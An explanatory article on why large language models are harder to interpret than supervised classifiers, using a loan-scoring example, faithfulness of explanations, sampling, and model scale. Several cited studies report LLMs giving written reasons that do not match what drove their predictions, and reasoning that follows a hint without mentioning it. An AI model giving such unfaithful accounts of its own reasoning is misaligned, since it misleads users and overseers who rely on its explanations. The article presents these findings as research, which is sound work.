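# Why generative models are harder to interpret than supervised models: global and local explanation

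## Four questions to ask of a model: how good and why, overall and in one case

A model's interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how it turns an input into an output. Researchers developed much of the field's vocabulary, and many of its methods, on models that predict a single label or number, such as whether a message is spam or whether a borrower will repay. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce open-ended text instead. How much of the earlier work applies to them depends on how the two kinds of model work.

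### Supervised models and language models

A supervised model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) describes a learning algorithm that takes many input-output pairs and returns a model that can predict the output for a new input. The input might be a CT scan, and the output the probability that the scan shows a tumour. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) gives a formal version, in which the data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from an unknown distribution and the aim is a function f whose prediction f(x) is close to the true y, as measured by a loss function. Developers then test f on pairs that they kept out of training. A separate rule often turns the prediction into an action, as when a spam filter discards every message whose predicted probability of being spam exceeds a threshold.

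A generative model learns the distribution of its data and can produce new text, images or other content from it. A large language model (LLM) is a generative model for text: a large neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a token being a word or piece of a word that the network handles as one unit. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The applicant's debts are", for example, it might give 0.5 to "high", 0.3 to "moderate" and 0.1 to "manageable", with the last tenth spread over everything else. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Usually it picks at random according to the probabilities, a step known as sampling. In this invented case about three runs in ten would continue with "moderate", and the rest of the text would build on that word. The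 probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Developers train an LLM on existing text, adjusting the network until it predicts each next token well. This is close to supervised learning on an enormous scale, but nobody has to write labels, because the "correct answer" is whatever came next in the document. That text need not be a true or useful reply to anyone's question, so developers tune the network further in a stage called post-training. In one common form, described in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), the model learns from examples and feedback that human annotators provide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from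 post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. The finished network typically has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can be used for many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing code and assessing loan applicants.

### Quality or explanation, whole model or single output

People who ask whether they can trust a model may want to know how good it is or why it behaves as it does. They may ask either question about the model in general or about one output, which makes four questions.

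| | How good is it? | Why does it do this? |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole model** | Global quality measure: a number for performance over many inputs, such as accuracy on a test set | Global explanation: an account of how the model behaves over all its inputs |
| **One output** | Local check: a test of whether this output is right or reliable | Local explanation: an account of why the model gave this output |

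*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the two columns by distinguishing decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. An explanation can misdescribe how the system reached a correct decision, or accurately describe how it reached a wrong one.

A good score does not explain how a model arrived at its predictions. Lipton points out that most metrics need only the predictions and the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. He imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn that orange means basketball and score very well, even on held-out photographs from the same set. The score would not reveal this rule, which would lead the classifier to label a pumpkin as a basketball.

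A true explanation can describe a bad model. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. That correctly describes what the model computed, and it probably fitted the hospital records too, since asthmatic patients presumably received more aggressive treatment and survived more often. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might withhold from asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

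The answers in the table can differ between rows as easily as between columns. A model with 95% accuracy is wrong in one case out of twenty on average, but that figure doesn't show whether it is wrong in a particular case. Lipton suggests that someone deciding whether to hand control to a model may care about which examples it gets right as well as how many. People lose little by relying on a model that makes mistakes where they do too, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor, whatever its average accuracy.

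The terminology for the right-hand column is inconsistent. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from a risk framework that the agency is now revising, uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and "interpretability" for what its output means, given the system's purpose. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this usage with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should find a mechanic. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, report that explainability has no common definition. They cite IBM's usage, which is nearly the reverse of NIST's, with interpretability concerning a model's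 inner workings and explainability the reasons for its output. Many authors treat the words as synonyms. Asking which of the four questions an author is answering is usually safer than relying on either word.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Explanations need their own tests of quality, for both faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, worse than an obviously poor one.

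An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. In a thought experiment of Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what drove the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

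One way around the problem is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose own form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that nobody can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues strongly for inherently interpretable models. If a post-hoc explanation matched the original model everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. So any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases. Even an explanation that matched every prediction could misdescribe how the model makes them. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race, a second model could reproduce its predictions using race, a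 factor that the first model never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, so they would measure it by degrees and ask for which tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. They also warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be verified. Researchers once took attention, the weights with which a neural network combines parts of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Measuring faithfulness by degrees seems right, but it depends on being able to tell the cases where an explanation is faithful from those where it isn't.

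Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a general trade-off in which simpler models are less accurate on complex tasks. Rudin disputes this for structured data with meaningful features, and reports from a project on electrical grid failures in New York City that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the results and repair the data brought significant improvements. The dispute matters a good deal for loans but less for writing prose, because no readable model can write prose nearly well enough. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe early statistical language models that estimated each word from the few words before it, so a person could look up any entry in the model's table. But the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the context, and these models predicted poorly when the context was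 long.

### A loan model with nothing hidden

Credit scoring is one of the places where readable models are in everyday use. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, as Lipton notes; its inputs include debt ratio and the number of late payments. A much smaller invented model will do here. Suppose a lender fits a logistic regression to past applications, each marked approved or refused, and obtains

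log-odds of approval = −1 + 0.04 × income in thousands − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. To get back from log-odds z to the probability, one computes p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An applicant has an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment:

| Part of the formula | Coefficient | Applicant's value | Contribution |
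|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.0 |
| Income (thousands) | 0.04 | 50 | +2.0 |
| Debt ratio | −3 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| **Log-odds** | | | **−1.0** |

Log-odds of −1.0 correspond to a probability of 0.27, so a lender that approves at one half or more would refuse.

The coefficients are the global explanation. They hold for every applicant, and together with the starting value they are the model. The three products in the last column are the local explanation. They agree exactly with the global explanation because each is a coefficient multiplied by this applicant's figure. Räz attributes the readability of linear models to this sort of property. The inputs do not interact, so their contributions add up. The same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so the local shape of the function is also its global shape. The applicant can use the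 formula to calculate that an income of 75 thousand would have brought the probability to one half.

The agreement holds only on the log-odds scale. Without the missed payment, this applicant's probability would rise from 0.27 to 0.45. For someone with an income of 120 thousand and a debt ratio of 0.2, the same change would raise it from 0.92 to 0.96. The contributions also depend on the applicant used for comparison, who here has zero in every field. Measured against a typical income of 60 thousand, this applicant's income of 50 thousand contributes −0.4 instead of +2.0. The coefficient is the same in both cases, but the two comparisons would produce different refusal letters.

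Explaining the loan formula faithfully does not explain lending either. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when inputs correlate, coefficients no longer reliably show how much each input contributes to the outcome. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Räz treats this as a problem of understanding the world with a model, which is separate from understanding the model itself. Changing the last coefficient in the loan formula from −0.8 to +0.8 would make the formula reward missed payments, but it would be just as readable.

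A linear model can lose its advantage in transparency as it grows, even if its form stays the same. Lipton observes that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network, because no one can hold it all in mind at once. Räz agrees and adds that size has this effect on every kind of model.

The coefficients don't show how good the model is. To measure that, the lender has to run the formula on held-back applications and count how often its decisions match the recorded ones. For one applicant, the lender checks whether the refusal that follows from a probability of 0.27 matches the recorded decision, since the probability itself is neither right nor wrong. Both checks are easy because the records contain the answers.

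### The same applicant, assessed in prose

If we give an LLM the same three facts and ask for a written assessment, the result might be two paragraphs that describe the income as adequate, the debt ratio as a concern and the missed payment as minor, and end by recommending a smaller loan.

A generative model that writes loan assessments provides neither the global nor the local explanation. None of its billions of parameters is a weight for income or missed payments, so there are no coefficients to list and no products to add up. Its quality is also harder to judge, both overall and in one case, because the records no longer supply a correct answer to compare with each output. The model may recommend "a smaller loan", which matches neither label in the records. Two good assessments may have hardly a sentence in common, and one assessment may be right about the debt but wrong about the payment.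 If the output is sampled, a second run may recommend refusal.

A lender can get part of this back by asking the model for a number. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small open LLMs the details of real loans from the platform LendingClub and asked each for a probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. The probabilities could then be scored against the loans' actual outcomes in the ordinary way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of good loans above bad ones, the LLMs scored 0.61 to 0.67, and LightGBM, a supervised model that combines many decision trees, scored 0.73. The gap is poor evidence about current systems, because the LLMs dated from 2024 and had no training on the task, so the more lasting result is that LLMs can be scored this way.

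The coefficients did not come back with it. To find out what drove the predictions, the researchers had to use SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. They had to use it on LightGBM too. They call LightGBM a transparent baseline, but their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees, too many for a person to read. So at least some of the explanation is lost because of the model's size and form, and would be lost even if the output were a single number.

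Unlike the loan formula, the LLM can give reasons in words for its assessment. A sentence such as "the debt ratio is a concern" looks like a local explanation, but it is more output from the same network and may not reflect how the network reached its assessment. In the LendingClub study, the written output of all three LLMs linked a higher debt-to-income ratio to a lower chance of repayment. But for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, SHAP indicated that high ratios increased the predicted chance of repayment.

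*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on three financial tasks, asked four small LLMs whether each input had a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared their answers with SHAP. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 50%; guessing would give 33%. Asking for a reason as well raised the best model's agreement to 57%. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers more on the inputs' names, such as "cash" and "profit", than on how they used the inputs. The test was rough, because it asked about each input in general rather than for a particular applicant, and SHAP's figures were estimated from 250 cases per dataset. Still, a lender who copied such explanations into a refusal letter would have little reason to believe that they were the actual reasons for the refusal.

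## What changes when the output is a text instead of a label

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) is an early paper that lists reasons why generative models are harder to explain than earlier classifiers. Their outputs are complex and often result from several rounds of conversation. The models are larger, learn from more varied data, serve more varied users and work alongside other software, such as search engines. Outsiders cannot see inside most commercial models. Explanations are also harder to test, and when a model explains itself in words, the explanation can contain the same errors as its other output.

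Restatements from 2025 and 2026 differ on which reasons matter most. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, emphasize randomness and the form of the inputs and outputs. *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025) attributes the difficulty to scale, meaning billions of parameters and vast training datasets. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention randomness, scale and the opacity of training. If scale is the cause, a small generative model should be easy to explain and a very large classifier should not.

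The argument that generative models are harder to interpret because they produce text has five premises. A generated text contains many decisions, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and sampling can produce different texts from the same prompt. People can also put almost anything into the prompt, and the output may depend on earlier turns, retrieved documents, tools and hidden instructions.

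### Many decisions in one output

A yes/no label carries, on average, at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. In the invented sentence about the applicant's debts, "high" had a probability of 0.5 and carries 1 bit, while "manageable" had a probability of 0.1 and carries 3.3 bits. If all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, each token would carry 16.6 bits, and a 200-token text would carry about 3,300 bits.

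Real text carries far less information, because the context makes a few tokens much more likely than the rest. Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English passages and estimated about 1 bit per character. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to measure an average of about 3.7 bits per token across 925 Reddit stories, or about 740 bits for 200 tokens. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates 0.74 bits per character for long-form prose from GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose. At four characters per token, the GPT-5 estimate gives about 600 bits for 200 tokens.

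The prompt narrows the choice further. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures the remaining choice with a "branching factor", the effective number of choices at each token. A branching factor of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it chose evenly between two tokens every time. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, had a branching factor of 1.28 on science and mathematics questions. Another model had about 2.2 when writing stories, down from about 4 before post-training. Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 1.28 gives roughly 70 bits of uncertainty, and 2.2 gives roughly 220. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the researchers sampled less randomly for the questions, but both are far above one bit.

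Bits are an imperfect measure of how much there is to explain. A switch from "large" to "big" can carry as many bits as a switch from "approve" to "refuse". If the software always picks the most probable token, each prompt has only one possible reply, which carries zero bits, but a reader may still want to know the reason for any sentence in it. The number of aspects people can ask about is a better reason to think that a text has more to explain than a label. In Schneider's terms, a label is a single decision, while a generated text or image contains a decision for each of its aspects, such as tone, style and meaning.

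Goethals and colleagues deal with this by explaining one aspect of the text at a time. They pass the generated text to a classifier that scores it for an aspect such as toxicity or political leaning, and treat the generator and classifier as one system whose output is that score. Explanation methods designed for labels can then be applied. But the explanation covers only the chosen aspect and is only as good as the classifier. A lender could use this approach to explain why an assessment recommends refusal, but would need a separate analysis to explain why it describes the missed payment as minor.

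Supervised models can have the same problem. A translation system trained on pairs of sentences is supervised by the usual definition, and its output is a text. This premise is therefore more about the kind of output than the kind of training.

### How early words affect later ones

In the loan formula, each input affects the result once, and all the inputs are there from the start. When an LLM writes, the applicant's debts can affect the tenth sentence directly or through the nine sentences before it. Suppose that the word after "The applicant's debts are" changes how often the finished assessment recommends refusal:

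| Next word | Probability | Finished assessments that recommend refusal |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.5 | 80% |
| moderate | 0.3 | 30% |
| manageable | 0.1 | 10% |
| anything else | 0.1 | 50% |

Before the software picks the word, the chance of a refusal is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Once it has picked "high", the chance rises to 0.8, although nothing about the applicant has changed. An explanation that cites only the applicant's finances would leave out one of the causes, the choice of word.

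*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that a single token can redirect a whole text, as when a story continues with "hotel" instead of "spaceship". It also predicts that most of the likely alternatives change only the wording. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how common such forks are, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. They took one answer per question and went through it token by token, or sentence by sentence for the model with longer reasoning. At each point, they had the model write 200 new continuations for every reasonably likely next token and recorded the option selected in each continuation. This took 1.77 billion tokens in total. The probabilities of the options stayed flat or drifted slowly over most of an answer, but changed sharply at a few points.

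That is encouraging because an explanation could concentrate on the few tokens that matter, but other influences build up more gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. They selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from the opening sentences of that reasoning, so the hint could act only through text the model had already written. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

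Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, so later tokens are more predictable than earlier ones. When they replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model went on writing. The fall therefore comes at least partly from the model conditioning on its own output. A supervised model that emits one label has no earlier output to condition on.

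### Why these probabilities, and why this draw?

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) treats the network's calculation of the probabilities and the software's draw from them as separate processes, so "why this output?" becomes two questions. The network, the prompt and the text so far explain the probabilities, but nothing about the applicant explains why the draw produced "high" instead of "moderate".

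A counterfactual explanation, a common kind of local explanation, identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the loan formula, raising income from 50 to 75 thousand was one such change. This method is harder to apply to an LLM because, as Goethals and colleagues point out, running the model again on the same prompt may also change the output. A different output after a change to the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt caused it. They ask instead how a change to the prompt alters the probability of a given kind of output.

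Answering that takes many runs. Suppose that deleting the missed payment from the prompt lowers the true rate of refusals from 55% to 35%. With 20 runs of each prompt, the measured difference would have a standard error of 15 points, too large to be sure that the deletion had any effect. With 200 runs of each, it would be about 5 points. Bigelow and colleagues confirmed that the noise in their own estimates shrank at this rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

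An applicant may still want to know what would have happened on that one occasion. Software can draw a token by adding Gumbel noise, a type of random number, to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how to store these numbers and reuse them with a changed prompt, so that only the prompt differs between runs. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method and notes that it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the token from the first run stays the same unless another token has become more likely relative to it. If a change to the prompt moved the probability of "high" from 0.6 to 0.7 and that of "moderate" from 0.4 to 0.3, a run that produced "high" before would produce it again, whereas a fresh draw would produce "moderate" three times in ten.

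Beckers objects that fixing the noise builds in a preference for outputs close to the original, when the purpose of a counterfactual explanation is to find changes that lead to a different output. Beckers would instead run the model on the new prompt as often as necessary, which also works for commercial models whose sampling software users can't access. This seems right for explaining a loan refusal. The applicant needs to know what raises or lowers the chance of approval, and the stored noise, like a coin toss, is not a reason to refuse a loan. Fixing the noise is more useful to a developer who wants to see the effect of an edit with less random variation.

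Developers can also remove the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The LLM then becomes, at least approximately, a deterministic function from prompts to texts. There is no longer a random draw to explain, but the text is as long as before, each token still depends on the earlier ones, and the network is no easier to read. Randomness makes an LLM harder to explain, but it is not the main reason LLMs are opaque.

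### Open-ended prompts, conversations and tools

The loan formula accepts three numbers, and anyone can work out what it does with every combination, but a prompt to a generative model can be a loan file, a poem or a computer program. Schneider notes that nobody can anticipate every application of a system that takes any text or image, so a global explanation must cover more behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing Singapore's financial regulator, report that banks usually train conventional AI for a specific use but apply generative AI to a wider range of tasks, some of which lack readily available ground truth.

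A prompt is harder to divide into parts than a row of figures. Goethals and colleagues observe that most counterfactual methods treat the input as a set of features whose order doesn't matter. With a prompt, an analyst has to decide whether the parts are words, sentences or whole documents, and whether to delete a part, mask it or replace it with a synonym. Each choice can lead to a different explanation. The difficulty comes from the input being text, so supervised models such as neural spam filters have it too.

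The user's prompt may also be only part of what the model receives. In the chat systems that Schneider describes, a separate program may search the web, add what it finds to the prompt, and instruct the model to answer from that content. Developers often add instructions that users never see. An explanation based only on the user's words could miss the text that determined the reply.

In a conversation, each reply affects what the person writes next, which in turn affects the model's later replies. Schneider mentions an experiment in which people negotiating prices with an LLM asked for its decision criteria and used the answers to get better deals, so asking for an explanation changed the later outputs. News of outside events can also change the outputs. When Yang and colleagues gave models a partly completed plan and then news that upset it, the branching factor was higher than when the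 news was that everything was going as expected.

All of this is possible without generation. A bank could connect a classifier to retrieved records and call it repeatedly as a case develops. But a classifier usually has fixed input fields, while an LLM can take in a search result, a user's complaint and its own previous answer as one long text.

### Readable generators and unreadable classifiers

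Generative models are much older than chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026) classifies classic Bayesian networks as generative because they model the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels and can in principle both predict labels and produce new samples.

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest Bayesian networks, is easy to read. Take an invented spam filter in which 40% of messages are spam. The word "prize" is 20 times as common in spam as in other mail, and "meeting" is one fifth as common. For a message made up of these two words, the log-odds of spam are

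ln(0.4/0.6) + ln 20 + ln 0.2 = −0.4 + 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.0

which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The contributions add up just as in the loan formula. The same model can write messages by choosing "spam" or "not spam" and then drawing words at the frequencies for that class. The messages would be gibberish, because each draw ignores the words before it.

A small Markov chain chooses each word based on the previous one. Its table might specify that "the" leads to "loan" with probability 0.6 and to "applicant" with probability 0.4, with a similar row for every other word. The chain can generate text of any length, its early words affect later ones, and it picks words at random. Yet anyone can explain any word it generates by looking up one row, except for the random draw itself. So long outputs, dependence between words and randomness are not enough to make a model opaque, even together.

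| Model | Long output | Output becomes input | Random draws | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, writing messages | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small Markov chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep image classifier | No | No | No | Mostly not |
| LLM, probability of "yes" as its first word | No | No | No | Mostly not |
| LLM at temperature zero | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly not |
| Image generator with one random starting point | Yes | No | At the start only | In part |

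A model can also be opaque without generating anything. InceptionV1, a supervised image classifier, became a standard example of an unreadable network, partly because one of its neurons responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). An LLM whose only output is the probability of "yes" makes one pass through the network and gives one number, like any classifier, and that number is still hard to explain.

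The premises apply differently to images. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) attributes the difficulty to random hidden variables and high-dimensional representations. A generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, starts from random numbers and uses a fixed calculation to turn them into the whole picture at once, so no part of the picture is an input to another part. Researchers have matched some units inside such generators to recognisable concepts. Diffusion models start from noise and clean it up in steps. Each step depends on the one before but revises the whole image. An uncompressed image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about 6.3 million bits, and a user could ask about almost any detail.

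### Showing the working

A model may sometimes be easier to explain when its output depends on what it has already written. Unlike an image classifier, an LLM can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a reader can follow the steps.

Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons in writing, for a yes-or-no answer on whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They selected eight prompts on which its answers varied from run to run, with 46% "yes" on average, so the model is probably less consistent here than usual. They had it write many chains of reasoning and restarted each one from every sentence, to see how the rate of "yes" changed after different kinds of sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the answer towards "no", and irrelevant facts, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often did too.

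A one-bit answer can therefore depend on a long chain of sampled text, and researchers can intervene at points in that text. The objection that a model that writes can show its working is partly right, because researchers can resample the written steps to measure their effect on the answer. There is much less support for taking the stated reasons at face value, as the LLMs' mistaken accounts of their own credit predictions suggest.

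### Scale, or the range of data?

The small Markov chain and the deep classifier suggest that size may be what makes a model hard to interpret. A recent dispute about neurons, the small units that make up a network, gives some evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that in one LLM only a small share of neurons matters much for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the test to 23 open models and counts how many neurons each needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons, so anyone tracing one of its predictions would have far more of them to examine.

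Model size doesn't fully explain why models are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay also from Goodfire. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also thinks most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Single parts of a large model may be more readable than most researchers believed, in which case the larger problem would be the number of parts and how they combine.

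These studies examine how a network predicts one token. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 such predictions, each depending on the tokens before it, and each token is usually sampled at random from the predicted probabilities. Scale and architecture largely determine how hard one prediction is to explain, whether it comes from a classifier or an LLM. A classifier makes only one prediction per input, but explaining an LLM's reply also involves explaining how its many predictions are linked and how sampling affected them.

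In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 14 November 2026, the pseudonymous user testingthewaters (2026) proposes a different cause and asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire work drew on. testingthewaters argues that people interpret LLMs to anticipate what they will do in new situations, so explanations that work on familiar text prove little. The user suggests harder material: invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings known to cause strange behaviour, developers' hidden instructions and attempts to get around safeguards. The user also suggests a simple test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

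The post reports no experiments, and its text doesn't fully support its title. InceptionV1 became readable with no change to its training data, so the data alone can't have determined how hard it was to interpret. A Markov chain built from the whole web would have an enormous table, but each row would be as easy to read as before. The argument is much stronger as a warning about evidence. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two sparse autoencoders trained for the same small chat model, one on a general collection of text and the other on chat data. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's internal activity as a list of features that people can try to label. The researchers had hoped to train one once and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely.

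A classifier that had to sort every kind of document would also be hard to test, because its inputs would vary so much. Text generators have the further problem that each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. One unlikely token can therefore lead to a kind of text that the tests didn't cover, even when the prompt is an ordinary loan application.

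## Measuring the quality of a whole model

### Testing the loan formula

A lender can test the loan formula on 1,000 past applications that it kept out of the fitting. In this invented test, its staff had approved 700 of them and refused 300, and the formula's decisions compare with theirs as follows:

| | Staff approved | Staff refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula approves** | 660 | 60 |
| **Formula refuses** | 40 | 240 |

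Accuracy is the share of the formula's decisions that match the records, which is (660 + 240)/1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of the formula's approvals that were correct, 660/720 or 92%. Recall is the share of the recorded approvals that the formula also approved, 660/700 or 94%. The same measures are lower for refusals, with a precision of 86% (240/280) and a recall of 80% (240/300). Accuracy is least informative when one outcome is rare. If the staff had refused only 50 of the 1,000, a rule that approved everyone would be 95% accurate but identify none of the refusals.

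These figures also depend on the threshold. A lender that approved at a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would approve fewer people, usually with higher precision and lower recall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every threshold, the share of recorded approvals that the formula approves against the share of recorded refusals that it approves. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen approved applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen refused one. If two approved applicants score 0.9 and 0.6 and two refused ones score 0.7 and 0.27, the approved applicant scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The scores in the LendingClub study were AUCs.

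A different sample of 1,000 applications would have given a slightly different accuracy. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the accuracy is 90% plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points.

The interval allows only for luck in which applications ended up in the test. For the score to mean anything about future use, three assumptions must also hold:

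- The model has one fixed task, here to reproduce the staff's decisions.
- Every test case has a ground truth.
- The test cases resemble the cases in use, ideally because both are random draws from the same population.

Any of these can fail for the loan formula too. After a recession, for example, new applicants may differ considerably from those in the records. Financial regulators have made some of this into rules. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that when firms use a model to determine how much capital a bank or insurer must hold, international standards require them to check that it is fit for its purpose and predicts well. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates also expects firms to monitor whether changed conditions have affected a model's performance.

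### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well an LLM predicts an existing text, which is close to what the model learned to do in training. It is the probability of the whole text, adjusted for length:

perplexity = [P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 16^(1/4) = 2. A perfect score is 1. The 3.7 bits per token for Reddit stories correspond to a perplexity of 2^3.7, or about 13. Like the branching factor, perplexity is an effective number of choices per token, but it describes the model's uncertainty about someone else's text rather than text the model generates.

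All three assumptions can hold for perplexity. The task is always to predict the next token, the ground truth is the token that came next, and developers can test on held-back text from the same sources as the training text. However, few users want this task done. When someone on a forum asks whether to take out a second loan to repay the first, the next post may be a joke, an advertisement or bad advice, and a model with excellent perplexity will give such replies a high probability. Developers use post-training to correct this. Schneider describes two stages. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with the desired responses, and alignment tuning uses human judgements such as rankings of the model's answers.

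Perplexity also gives every token equal weight. Suppose a single word in a 200-token loan assessment states the verdict, and two models differ only in the probability they assign to that word, 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Their perplexities differ by only about 1%, since 9^(1/200) is 1.011. Comparing perplexities can also mislead when models split text into tokens differently. If a second model split the four-token text above into two longer tokens and gave the text the same total probability of 1/16, its perplexity would be 4 instead of 2.

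### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. In GSM8K, a model solves school math word problems and gets a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. The correct answers restore a ground truth, but people usually use the score to support a broader claim, here about multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence for such a claim.

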